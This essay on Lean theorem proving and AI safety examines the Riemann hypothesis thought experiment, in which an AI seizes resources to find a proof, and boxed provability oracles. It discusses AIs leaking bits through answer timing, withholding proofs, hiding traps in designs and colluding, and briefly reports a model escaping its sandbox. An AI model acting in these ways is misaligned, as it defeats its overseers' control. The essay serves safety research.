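# Mathematics and formal theorem proving as research with checkable goals

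## What a proof checker certifies and what "bounded" can mean

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematics in a language that a computer program, called a *proof assistant*, can check step by step. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are among the best known. For decades people slowly wrote such proofs by hand. AI systems now write them too, at lengths that nobody will read through. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof, 17 million lines of Lean long, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

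Formal theorem proving matters to AI safety because the task of proving a given formal statement has an end point that a program can recognize, unlike a task such as improving the economy. Whether this gives an AI system that does mathematics a bounded job depends on what the checking program certifies and on which of several meanings of "bounded" is intended.

### One very small theorem

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, the proof assistant that most AI systems for mathematics use:

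```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The part between the colon and the sign `:=` is the *formal statement*, and the part after it is the proof. The command `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. It is enough here because both sides compute to the same number. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 with a "next number" operation, so 1 is next(0) and 2 is next(next(0)). Addition has two rules: n + 0 is n, and n + next(m) is next(n + m). Hence 1 + 1 is 1 + next(0), which is next(1 + 0), which is next(1), which is 2. If the right-hand side were 3, Lean would report an error.

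Calculation is not always enough, even for facts that look just as easy. Coretto (2026), in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, contrasts n + 0 = n with 0 + n = n. The first is one of the two rules of addition, so there is nothing to prove. Neither rule covers 0 + n for an unknown n, so the second equation has to be proved by induction: it holds for 0, and if it holds for n, then 0 + next(n) is next(0 + n), which is next(n).

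The *kernel* is the small core of Lean that decides whether each step of a proof follows the rules. Schiller (2026) explains in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* that a statement in Lean is a type and a proof is a term of that type. Checking a proof is therefore the same sort of work that a compiler does when it rejects a word where a program needs a number. Tactics, which are commands like `rfl`, only help to build the term. The kernel checks the finished term by the same rules whether a person, a tactic or a language model produced it. Freer and Subramanian (2026) write in *Lean* that Lean suits AI-assisted mathematics because a small trusted program checks untrusted proofs.

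A user who has no proof yet can write the word `sorry` in its place:

```
theorem one_plus_one_again : 1 + 1 = 3 := by sorry
```

Lean compiles this with a warning, even though it is false. An axiom in Lean is a statement that the system takes as given, and `sorry` uses one called `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. Users can also add their own axioms. The *Axioms* chapter of the official manual, the Lean Language Reference, has an example that declares a falsehood as an axiom and then derives 2 = 5 from it in one line. To check for such axioms, users can run `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. A finished proof should rely on at most three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another picks an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects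 as equal when forming a quotient.

Writing the placeholder `sorry` after a statement is also an honest and convenient way to pose a problem. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, checked Alpöge's work using inputs that included a "challenge" file with five statements and no proofs. A program compared those statements with the ones that Alpöge's files prove. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends this sort of comparison for any proof that might be an attempt to mislead, and it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category.

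Hardly anyone writes proofs from the bare rules. *Mathlib*, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, held about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, and had 770 contributors and 28 maintainers who decide what goes in (Rothgang, 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). A new proof cites a library theorem by name instead of repeating its proof. The kernel has already checked that theorem, so the library can grow without making the kernel larger.

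### What the kernel leaves to people

For any checked theorem, we can ask whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses what its author meant, and whether it was worth proving.

The kernel settles whether a proof establishes its statement, as the dispute over Alpöge's archive illustrates. A critic named Nielsen noticed that one condition on the way to the Riemann hypothesis, which looked as if it should express a geometric fact, simply has the value "true" in every case, and concluded that the archive contained no proof of the hypothesis. Schiller compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed the observation and rejected the conclusion. Schiller's reply uses a toy example: a certificate with two entries, one trivially true and the other a proof that 5 = 2 + 3. The trivial entry does not affect the validity of the other. The steps inside a proof need not mean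 anything to a mathematician, so long as the kernel is sound and the last line is the intended statement. AI agents have turned out to be good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how proofs are rechecked with several independently written kernels in response.

Human readers have to judge what the formal statement means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example in which someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This is a *misformalization*, a formal statement that does not match what the mathematician meant. An AI system asked to prove it could search forever,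 or could refute it in one line, and the kernel would be right to accept the refutation.

An expert spots that slip at a glance. Other slips are harder to find, because the meaning of a statement depends on every definition it uses. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a line or two and uses definitions that specialists have vetted. By contrast, Xena describes an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of the important ones. According to Xena, the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through. This is decent evidence, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false, but it falls well short of a reader confirming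 the definitions.

"What was meant" may also never have been written down in full. Coretto formalized arguments behind five textbook results in statistics and traced every condition that the formal versions needed. Of the 32 conditions, the textbooks stated 22 and assumed 9 without stating them. The last one concerned a step that cites the law of large numbers in a case its ordinary form does not cover. The textbook theorems are still true, because a stronger known result covers that case. The kernel does not detect unnecessary hypotheses either, since it certifies only that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses in the statement.

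The kernel's verdict doesn't measure a theorem's worth, since the kernel checks a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 by the same procedure it would apply to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and would return the same verdict. The text of a statement doesn't show its worth either. Fermat's equation looks much like many other equations in whole numbers, and much of its importance came from the theory that people built while failing to solve it. *AI for Mathematics*, a survey by Ju and Dong (2026), argues that the true value of a proof lies in the insights and tools it gives to the rest of mathematics. On that view, a correct proof of an important statement can still have most of its value yet to come. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof within a day, and said in the same announcement that they looked forward to work explaining the ideas in it.

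### Why checking is cheaper than finding

A proof checker only has to verify the steps it is given, while anyone searching for a proof has to choose those steps from many possible ones. If a proof has 30 steps and 20 moves are possible at each, the checker verifies 30 moves, but a blind search could have to try 20³⁰ sequences, or roughly 10³⁹. Ju and Dong describe how this explosion held back the symbolic theorem provers of the last century, and how machine learning revived the field by supplying good guesses about where to search.

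Proof checking has become fast. De Moura reports that one of the newer kernels checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years. Sutherland reports that the same kernel accepted its full proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, while another, written independently, took just under 28 minutes on 80.

Checking a proof usually takes less computation than finding one, but it can still take a lot. Schiller needed 52 hours on a 20-core machine to compile the same archive from source, because compiling reruns all the tactics as well as checking the terms they produce. A single step can also hide a long calculation. In Sutherland's tests, five of the 175,187 files exceeded one checker's default limit on computation, and passed once Sutherland raised it.

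Writing a known proof in formal language used to be forbiddingly slow. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* cites a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk of about one working week for each page of an undergraduate textbook. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, which is the post's guess, OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow would have taken 132,800 hours of human work to formalize. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. The comparison is loose, since it sets human working hours against clock hours on a system that used a great deal of computing, but that alone would not explain so large a difference.

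Because proofs are easier to check than to find, mathematics is well suited to *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things, receives a score for each attempt and shifts towards whatever scored well. Most valuable work is hard to score. It takes years to learn whether a business plan works, and a human judge of essays is slow and open to flattery. For a formal proof, the score can be 1 if the kernel accepts it and 0 if it does not, and a computer can produce millions of these scores. Coretto notes that the error message from a failed attempt can also guide the next one. But Ju and Dong list rewards that are too rare and chains of steps that are too long among the obstacles, and a system that almost never finds a proof learns very little because nearly all its scores are zero.

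They also see a limit in the method itself. Programs that improve their answers against a scoring function have found record-breaking mathematical objects. But nobody has a scoring function for the concepts and theories that connect one area of mathematics with another, and these programs do not try to form them. The kernel can score a proof attempt only after someone has supplied a statement to prove.

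A formal target comes with a sure sign of success but, in general, no sign of failure. A program could list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one with the kernel. It would eventually find a proof if one existed, but otherwise it would run forever, and its lack of success would never show that it should give up. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide which statements are provable.

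### Five senses of "bounded"

"Bounded" can refer to any of five properties of a mathematical task. These properties are easy to confuse, and everyday tasks have some of them without the others.

1. *Checkable success*: a fixed procedure recognizes when the work has met its goal. A person hunting for lost house keys has this, because the key either turns in the lock or does not. Nothing limits how many drawers the person empties or how long the hunt goes on.
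2. *Stopping on success*: the system does no further work once it has met the goal. An electric kettle switches itself off when the water boils. Leave the lid open, though, and the steam may miss the sensor, in which case a kettle without a timer just keeps boiling.
3. *Capped search*: someone limits the time, money or computation in advance, whether or not a proof turns up. A three-hour examination ends at the bell, even if the task is an essay on justice and no fixed procedure could recognize a successful one.
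4. *Limited means*: the system may use only permitted tools and resources, and does not affect the world in other ways. A child at the kitchen table may have crayons and paper and strict orders about the wallpaper. What to draw, and when to start on another drawing, is up to the child.
5. *Given target*: someone other than the system has fixed the statement to be proved, or in ordinary life the job to be done. A homeowner who tells a gardener to get rid of the moles has fixed the job, and has left open traps, poison and digging up the lawn.

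On its own, a proof assistant provides only a way to check success. Its kernel checks a finished proof. A separate program searches for that proof, with its own stopping rule, budget and access to tools, and the kernel's result does not depend on how that program behaved.

How a system treats its goal also matters. A *maximizer* picks whichever action has the highest expected score, so it has a use for any extra resource that raises the score even slightly. A *satisficer* accepts any action that reaches a set threshold and has no reason to go beyond it. A yes-or-no target does not make a system a satisficer, though it seems to suit one. A system that maximizes its probability of holding a valid proof can nearly always raise that probability a little by checking again or adding computers.

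This leaves two questions about AI systems that work on formal statements. The first is whether work with a checkable target is automatically bounded in the other four senses, or whether people have to add each bound separately. The second is whether choosing what to prove makes the work open-ended again, even if every proof has a checkable goal. *Open-ended research* has no final state that counts as done, and the researcher keeps choosing new questions and concepts. The supply of statements to prove is endless, so somebody or something has to choose among them.

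## The Riemann hypothesis thought experiment

Suppose someone asks a very capable AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis and gives it no other instructions. The problem is hard, more computers would help, and computers are made of matter. So the AI takes apart the solar system, including the people in it, and turns it into *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

The goal in this thought experiment sounds harmless, since an answer either way would hurt nobody. The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a function of complex numbers, lie on one vertical line in the complex plane, apart from a known family at the negative even numbers. The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a smooth estimate. The task has two of the five bounds, since a person chose the statement and a program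 could check the proof. But the AI has no limit on its search or its means, and it may not stop even after it has a proof.

### Where the story comes from

People usually credit the story to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Yudkowsky (2001) calls it the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length plan for an AI that would benefit people. The book's glossary credits Minsky with a slightly different wording, but qualifies this with "as I recall". A short Alignment Forum entry describes the scenario as one that "possibly originates" with Minsky, but much of its wording matches Yudkowsky's glossary, so it adds little independent evidence.

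Yudkowsky describes two ways the catastrophe could happen. In one, the AI has a sound overall goal, such as helping people, and works on the hypothesis because somebody asked it to. It plans too narrowly and overlooks that its method would kill the person who asked. Yudkowsky compares this to putting on shoes before socks, and thinks designers can prevent it. A simple warning sign, such as how many grams of matter a plan would affect, could make the AI spend longer working out the consequences. An AI able to rebuild the solar system should also be able to foresee the effect on the people living there. And if AIs were prone to this sort of mistake, researchers would see many small ones in the laboratory first.

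Alternatively, somebody could make the proof the AI's only ultimate goal, which Yudkowsky regards as totally reckless. A person who wants a proof has reasons for wanting it, needs to be alive to receive it, and does not want it badly enough to kill six billion people. An AI whose only goal is the proof lacks those reasons. More intelligence would not restore them, because an AI that foresaw the deaths would still have no goal of preventing them.

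In 2001, Yudkowsky proposed giving the AI the reasons for a task along with the task itself. On his account, a precise goal is dangerous because it leaves out everything else that the person giving it cares about. This contradicts the natural hope that small, precise goals, like those in mathematics, are safe.

Nick Bostrom retold the story in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) summarizes his version, in which the AI converts the solar system to get as much computing power as possible for the problem. Bostrom calls this kind of failure "infrastructure profusion," in which an AI keeps building equipment for some goal, however modest, and crowds out everything else. The AI has read its instructions correctly and may well deliver a correct proof.

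### An agent that is 99.9% sure

An AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have a use for more computers, and it may still have a use for them after it finds a proof.

Suppose the AI's utility is 1 if it ends up with a correct proof and 0 if it does not. Its expected utility is the probability that it ends up with a correct proof. If it has found a proof that it is 99.9% sure is right and stops there, its expected utility is 0.999. If it takes over more computers, it can check the proof again. If this would catch and repair nine errors out of ten, its expected utility would rise to 0.999 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.9999, a gain of 0.0009.

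That gain is tiny, but a maximizer will pursue any gain greater than zero. Another round would add 0.00009, and the one after that 0.000009. All the later gains together can never exceed 0.001, because utility cannot exceed 1, but every gain is still above zero. A cap on utility therefore limits how much the agent can gain, but not how much it will use up to gain it. Yudkowsky argues, without the numbers, that converting the whole solar system may bring only an extremely small benefit but is still desirable to an AI that places no value on the way things are now.

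The argument assumes that the extra step raises the probability of success on balance. Seizing computers might provoke people into switching the AI off and deleting its proof. An AI that could lose a conflict with people does better to stop at 99.9%, though this reason for restraint weakens as the AI becomes more capable.

Yudkowsky also considers goals that no later event can undo. Proving a theorem looks like one of these, since a theorem stays proved. Once an AI had met such a goal, every further action would be equally worthless to it, and Yudkowsky expects it would fall idle, continue with some leftover subgoal or act at random. But this would happen only if the AI were certain it had succeeded. An AI that was 99.9% sure could still gain from further action.

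Designers could penalize the agent for the resources it uses, make it a satisficer, or give it a proof checker that removes most of the agent's doubt. The table compares these changes, assuming that another round of checking takes 5,000 machine-hours.

| How the agent chooses | Score if it stops | Score if it goes on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes its chance of a correct proof | 0.999 | 0.9999 | Goes on |
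| Maximizes that chance minus 0.000001 per further machine-hour | 0.999 | 0.9949 | Stops |
| Accepts any plan with a chance of at least 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | Either |
| Maximizes its chance, after a machine check has cut the doubt to one in a billion | 0.999999999 | Higher by less than 0.000000001 | Goes on |

The charge for machine-hours has the strongest effect. If each machine-hour subtracts a millionth of a unit of utility, the first extra round justifies at most 900 machine-hours and the second at most 90, so the AI soon stops. The charge also limits the search before there is any proof. An AI that does nothing scores 0, and no plan can score more than 1 before the charge is subtracted, so any plan that the AI expects to use more than a million machine-hours is worse than doing nothing.

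Together, a bounded utility and a penalty limit how much work the AI does, at least on average. But the designer has to choose the size of the penalty and what it covers. If it covers only the machine-hours the designer pays for, the AI incurs no penalty for using other people's computers or for anything else it destroys.

A satisficer with a threshold of 0.99 can stop at 0.999 or go on to 0.9999, because both are good enough. The threshold allows the resource-intensive plan without requiring it, so the outcome may depend on something as arbitrary as which plan the AI considers first. Before the AI has a proof, a threshold can even make things worse. If the plans that use few resources offer a 40% chance of success and only rebuilding the solar system offers 99%, the threshold rules out the smaller plans. Telling the AI to pick the acceptable plan that uses the fewest resources would fix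 the first problem but not the second.

A machine check reduces the doubt about a proof. But even if the remaining chance of an error is one in a billion, a maximizer with no penalty for computing will keep computing to reduce it further. With a penalty of a millionth of the full reward per machine-hour, it would use at most 3.6 more seconds of machine time, even if that could remove all the remaining doubt. A very small penalty is therefore enough after a machine check, but the designer still has to add it.

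Checking a proof always leaves some doubt. When the Lean and Mathlib communities checked the November 2026 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, two of the checkers they used had been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, but those formal proofs assume that set theory is consistent. The communities also ran the checks on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the source files could not affect the result. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate round of checks at the University of Waterloo, in which an independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, but a maximizer with free computing would have gone on to investigate whether set theory is consistent.

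A proof checker makes no difference until there is a proof to check. In the original story, the AI uses the solar system to search for a proof, and the resources such a search might need depend on how long proofs can be.

### No formula bounds the length of a proof

A short proof shows that no computer program can work out, for every statement, a limit on how long its proof could be. With such a limit, the AI could search up to that length and then give up, knowing that the statement had no proof. Without one, a designer can't always calculate a safe cap from the statement itself, for example from its length.

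Suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable statement of n characters had a proof of at most f(n) characters. Then a computer could decide whether any given statement is provable. It would count the statement's characters, compute f(n), write out every text of at most f(n) characters, and have the kernel check each one. If the alphabet has k characters, there are fewer than k^(f(n)+1) such texts, so the procedure would always finish, given enough time. If none of the texts was a proof of the statement, the statement would not be provable, because f guarantees that a provable statement has a proof among them. But Church and Turing showed that no procedure can decide which statements are provable, so there is no such f.

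Church and Turing showed that no general test can determine whether a statement is provable. One way to see why is to consider statements of the form "this program eventually stops". If the program does stop, a complete record of its run can serve as a proof. If it never stops, the statement is false, and a sound proof system will not prove it. A general test for provability would therefore tell us which programs stop, but Turing showed that no program can determine this for every program.

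Choosing a very fast-growing f would not help. Even if f(n) is 2ⁿ, or a tower of exponents n levels high, some provable statements have shortest proofs longer than f(n). A maximum does exist for each n, since there are only finitely many statements of n characters, but no program can compute it for every n.

All this concerns statements as a class, so it does not imply that the Riemann hypothesis, or any other particular statement, has a long proof. For any single provable statement, the bound is just a fixed number, the length of its shortest proof. Since November 2026, mathematicians have had an upper limit on that length for the Riemann hypothesis, which is Alpöge's 17 million lines of Lean on top of Mathlib.

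The proof may be much longer than necessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said the written version was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that it was actually 60,000. Alpöge had set out to make the Lean version long and guessed that most of it was unnecessary. Rubinstein's page already lists a shortened proof, dated 25 November.

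Some statements are *independent* of a set of axioms, meaning the axioms neither prove nor refute them. The best-known example is the continuum hypothesis, which concerns the sizes of infinite sets. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed between them that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, do not settle it. An AI that searched for a proof or refutation from those axioms would never finish. Mathematicians learned this by proving a theorem about the axioms, but no general method finds such a theorem for every independent statement. Even strong evidence that no proof exists would not stop a maximizer, because more computers would still have some value to it if it thought there was one chance in a million that a proof existed.

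Any cap on the search therefore has to come from the designer, who must choose a number of hours or dollars and accept that the search may end just short of a proof. Expert opinion is not a reliable guide to how large that number should be. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the forecasting site Metaculus pointed to about 2035 just before the announcement.

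### The proof of November 2026

Anthropic's model Claude had already tried once to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that in August 2026 an unreleased research version tried 650 ideas that did not work and used 60 subagents, which are further instances of the model that take on parts of a job. The attempt did improve a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the predicted line, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%.

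Anthropic describes the new bound as an unintended byproduct of the original request. Under the utility function above, the attempt would score 0, even though number theorists had reason to welcome it. The attempt also shows that a stopping point can be arbitrary, since nothing in the hypothesis made 650 failures the right moment to give up. Claude and Alpöge found a proof three months later.

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, wrote an account of the November proof, and Mowshowitz quotes it at length. The account's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, just under six weeks later. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that *Quanta Magazine* described the work as months of repeated, expert-guided effort with Claude.

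Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and then found the matching setting for the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One example involves Sergei Stepanov's older proof of an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The proof relies on expressions that equal zero several times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating these repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long when studying prime powers up to X, which Alpöge expected to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

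The released files prove the Riemann hypothesis and also the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. Alpöge expects the method to extend further. The work continued after the original goal was met because the people involved were interested in more than that one statement.

Alpöge's announcement left out how much computing the search had taken. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that he had not disclosed this and that he had a company with enormous computing resources behind him. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) adds that Alpöge worked with internal Claude models. OpenAI disclosed more about its 10,000-agent search on the equations of fluid flow. The time needed to check the Riemann proof is public because outsiders checked it. One independently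 written kernel took just under 28 minutes in Sutherland's tests, but this reveals very little about how much computing it took to find the proof.

The thought experiment assumes an agent for which more computing is always slightly better. It does not require that proving the hypothesis take computing on an astronomical scale. Anyone who believed it would was wrong, since even without a figure for the computing used, the proof clearly took far less than a solar system could provide. Claude's success is weak evidence about such an agent, because a mathematician chose the approach and judged the results, and a company controlled the computers. One success is also not enough to estimate how often such searches succeed, especially since people hear more about the ones that do, or to predict what a system would do after years of failure.

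Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning about capability. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the Riemann hypothesis the result that people had most often named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI, and he compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He reasoned that the same methods should make AI very good at anything that can be tested, including improving AI. Williams takes this possibility seriously but thinks it could be totally wrong, since AI models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The thought experiment also requires an agent whose only goal is the proof, and the November 2026 proof is not evidence of whether anyone will build one.

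This case mildly resembles Yudkowsky's point about lost reasons. Williams quotes Tao as saying, months before the proof, that mathematicians prize problems like this partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between fields. The kernel-checked proof met the formal goal but left much of that purpose unfulfilled. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof for human readers, with help from several AI models. The 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it did not prove outright. The search for the proof harmed nobody, so mathematicians can keep working on the explanation.

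The AI in Minsky's story does its damage because nothing limits the means it uses, and a checkable goal does not limit them. Some researchers have proposed limiting them by building an AI that can only output proofs. In July 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a model with strong mathematical abilities after it repeatedly acted outside its permitted environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* describes two cases, one where the task was to improve on a benchmark and one where it was an unspecified problem, but does not mention a proof in either.

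## Proposals for an AI that only outputs proofs

In AI safety, an *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions. It could not, for example, directly take the solar system apart to look for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But people read its answers and act on them, so a very capable oracle could still do harm through its users. Restricting an oracle to proofs is an attempt to limit it to harmless answers.

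### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* reaches the most restricted version through a dialogue, much of which is still in note form. Alice wants to build an oracle, and Bob keeps finding flaws in her plan. She starts with a computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with no robot arms and a single radio link to Earth. Bob suspects that the AI could do something clever with the radio waves, so Alice puts three layers of simulation between the AI and its hardware. Bob says it could manipulate whoever reads the answers, so Alice cuts the answers to a few bits. The AI could still convey almost 12 extra bits by choosing the second within an hour at which an answer arrives, so Alice fixes the time.

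She then wants to ask which of two policies would be better for getting the world safely past the dangers of advanced AI. The answer would be a single bit, but nobody could check it. An AI whose goals had gone wrong would name the policy that suited it or some future AI it expected to cooperate with.

Alice instead proposes that people choose a theorem in advance and have the AI output a proof of it from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. A separate program, the verifier, outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. Thermite then destroys the verifier with the proof inside it. *Relevant limited AI*, by Yudkowsky and alexei, describes a similar system and adds that the AI should not know the verifier's exact code, so that it is harder for the AI to write a fake proof that exploits a bug.

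The people outside still learn only one bit. But if the verifier is sound, the AI can no longer fake a 1, so a 1 means that the theorem has a proof. A 0 is much less informative, because there may be no proof, or the AI may have failed to find one, or it may have found one and withheld it. The AI can now influence people only by withholding proofs. Given ten theorems that it could prove, it could produce any of 1,024 patterns of answers by choosing which proofs to withhold.

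| Step | Bound it supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the theorem | Given target | How the AI searches |
| The AI sits in a sealed box | Limited means, while the seal holds | How much it computes inside |
| The verifier outputs 1 or 0 | Checkable success | What a 0 means |
| Thermite destroys the proof | Limited means, because nobody reads the proof | Whether the AI keeps running |
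| The answer comes out at a fixed time | Capped search, if someone also switches the AI off then | How late to set the deadline |

No step makes the AI stop once it has a proof. This hardly matters if the box contains the AI, because it can then only waste electricity. If the AI can affect the world outside the box, it poses the same problem as the maximizer in the thought experiment. The reliability of the 1 also depends on the verifier, and real proof checkers have accepted false proofs.

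A commenter in the discussion *How much friendliness is enough* asked whether it was easier to formalize a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis without leaving the box or a request to do whatever humanity would want on reflection. The first looks easier, but only half of it is mathematics. A proof assistant can represent the Riemann hypothesis as a formal statement and check a proof of it, but it can't check whether the AI stayed in the box while proving it.

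### Who thinks up the theorems

Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work" but calls it useless. When Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, Bob asks how that would save the world. Bob speaks for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group that Yudkowsky co-founded. Bob says its researchers have hardly ever known exactly which theorem they wanted but not whether it was provable, and that this has only lasted about a week each time. If they had owned the oracle from the start, Bob says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own field would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them".

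To prove that an AI will not resist when people switch it off, a team must first define mathematically what an AI is, what switching it off is and what counts as resisting. If a completely inert program satisfied the definition, the theorem would be true but useless. Writing definitions the team trusts may be harder than proving the theorem.

Yudkowsky and alexei make the complaint more general. They call a limited AI *relevant* if it can do some task that would greatly help prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. They know of no plan for doing this with a superhuman ability to tell which theorems are provable. They think an agreement to build only provability oracles would fail because humanity cannot coordinate well enough to keep to it, and the oracle gives nobody a way to stop others from building other kinds of AI. They leave open the problem of finding a task that would matter this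 much and that a limited AI could do safely, for instance because success is unusually easy to define or because the AI has so few options that people can foresee them all.

Yudkowsky would change course at once if somebody found a theorem whose proof would save the world. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him from a debate with Richard Ngo, where he imagines aliens who will give us a safe superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and a + b. In that case he would try to build a shallow prover that memorized a vast number of proof patterns and searched very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He thought this was plausibly much easier than building a safe general agent, though he also said he would not know how to do it without killing everybody. People prove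 theorems by setting themselves smaller goals along the way, using abilities that also help them make tools and manipulate each other, so a prover that worked the same way might also become able to make tools and manipulate people.

### Letting the oracle suggest theorems

If thinking up the theorems is the bottleneck, the oracle could do that too. Alice proposes that it show MIRI the form of a *tiling agent*, roughly an AI that can build successors and be confident that they will keep its goals. Bob worries about safety again, because the AI would be giving its users the outline of a design for other AIs and could hide a trap in it.

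One trap Bob mentions is Pascal's mugging. An agent that multiplies harms by their probabilities may give in to an absurd threat if the threatened harm is large enough to outweigh its tiny probability. A theorem that an agent's successors will keep its goals could be true of an agent with this weakness. The verifier would correctly return 1, because the theorem is not about threats.

Letting the AI suggest statements also undoes Alice's work on the output. A statement of 1,000 characters, in an alphabet of 100, can carry more than 6,600 bits. An oracle that is no longer given its target therefore also loses some of the limits on its means, even if its box is unchanged. People could write a list of 1,000 statements and let the AI point to one, which would convey only about 10 bits, but they would then have to think up the theorems themselves again.

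Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gives a partial answer for advice in general. An adviser scored on results has a reason to manipulate its client, because advice that the client ignores achieves nothing. Drexler would instead score the advice on how well things would go *if* the client took it. Suppose a team has a 20% chance of pursuing a theorem that would be worth 10 to it, and a 90% chance of pursuing another that would be worth 4. Scoring on expected results gives the first theorem 2 and the second 3.6, and the adviser could raise either score by flattering the team. Drexler's rule gives them 10 and 4, and flattery can't change those scores.

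This helps only if the AI has the goal its designers intended, and Bob is worried about an AI that does not. For that case, Drexler suggests having many systems, with different training and information, propose answers and criticize one another's. A conspiracy among them would have to include every critic, since any one could expose it. Bob thinks sufficiently advanced AIs could coordinate anyway, and claims to have proof. Drexler thinks arguments for such collusion rest on many unstated assumptions, and that systems clever enough to infer one another's existence would also infer that some of the others were unlike them. How safe it is to let an AI suggest theorems depends a good deal on who is right, and neither settles the question.

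### The case for math oracles

A *math oracle* is less restricted than the provability oracle. Besides asking it to prove theorems, users can ask for an object with some property, and it returns the object with a proof that the object has the property. Its supporters think it could help a safety team by solving the parts of the team's problem that are already well specified mathematically, and by proving that a finished AI has the properties it should have. Being able to request objects partly addresses Bob's complaint, because the team no longer has to design the object, though it still has to think up the property.

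The user has to specify the right property. Someone who wants a program for sorting lists might ask for one whose output is always in order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the oracle could prove that it does. The user also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Anyone would quickly notice this omission with a sorting program, but they might miss a similar one with a design for an AI. A careless or malicious user could also ask the oracle for a dangerous agent.

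Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, consider a more modest kind of oracle, a mathematical component that a larger AI system consults. They count computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, as primitive examples. These systems are powerful but not entirely reliable. One may give the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) without excluding n = −1, where the formula divides by zero and the correct answer is a logarithm. Proof assistants avoid this kind of error, but at the time they were poor at routine algebra. Sarma and Hay describe how the algebra system Maple and the proof assistant Isabelle together proved that n⁵ is at most 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards, which neither could do alone. Isabelle organized the induction, and Maple expanded (x + 1)⁵.

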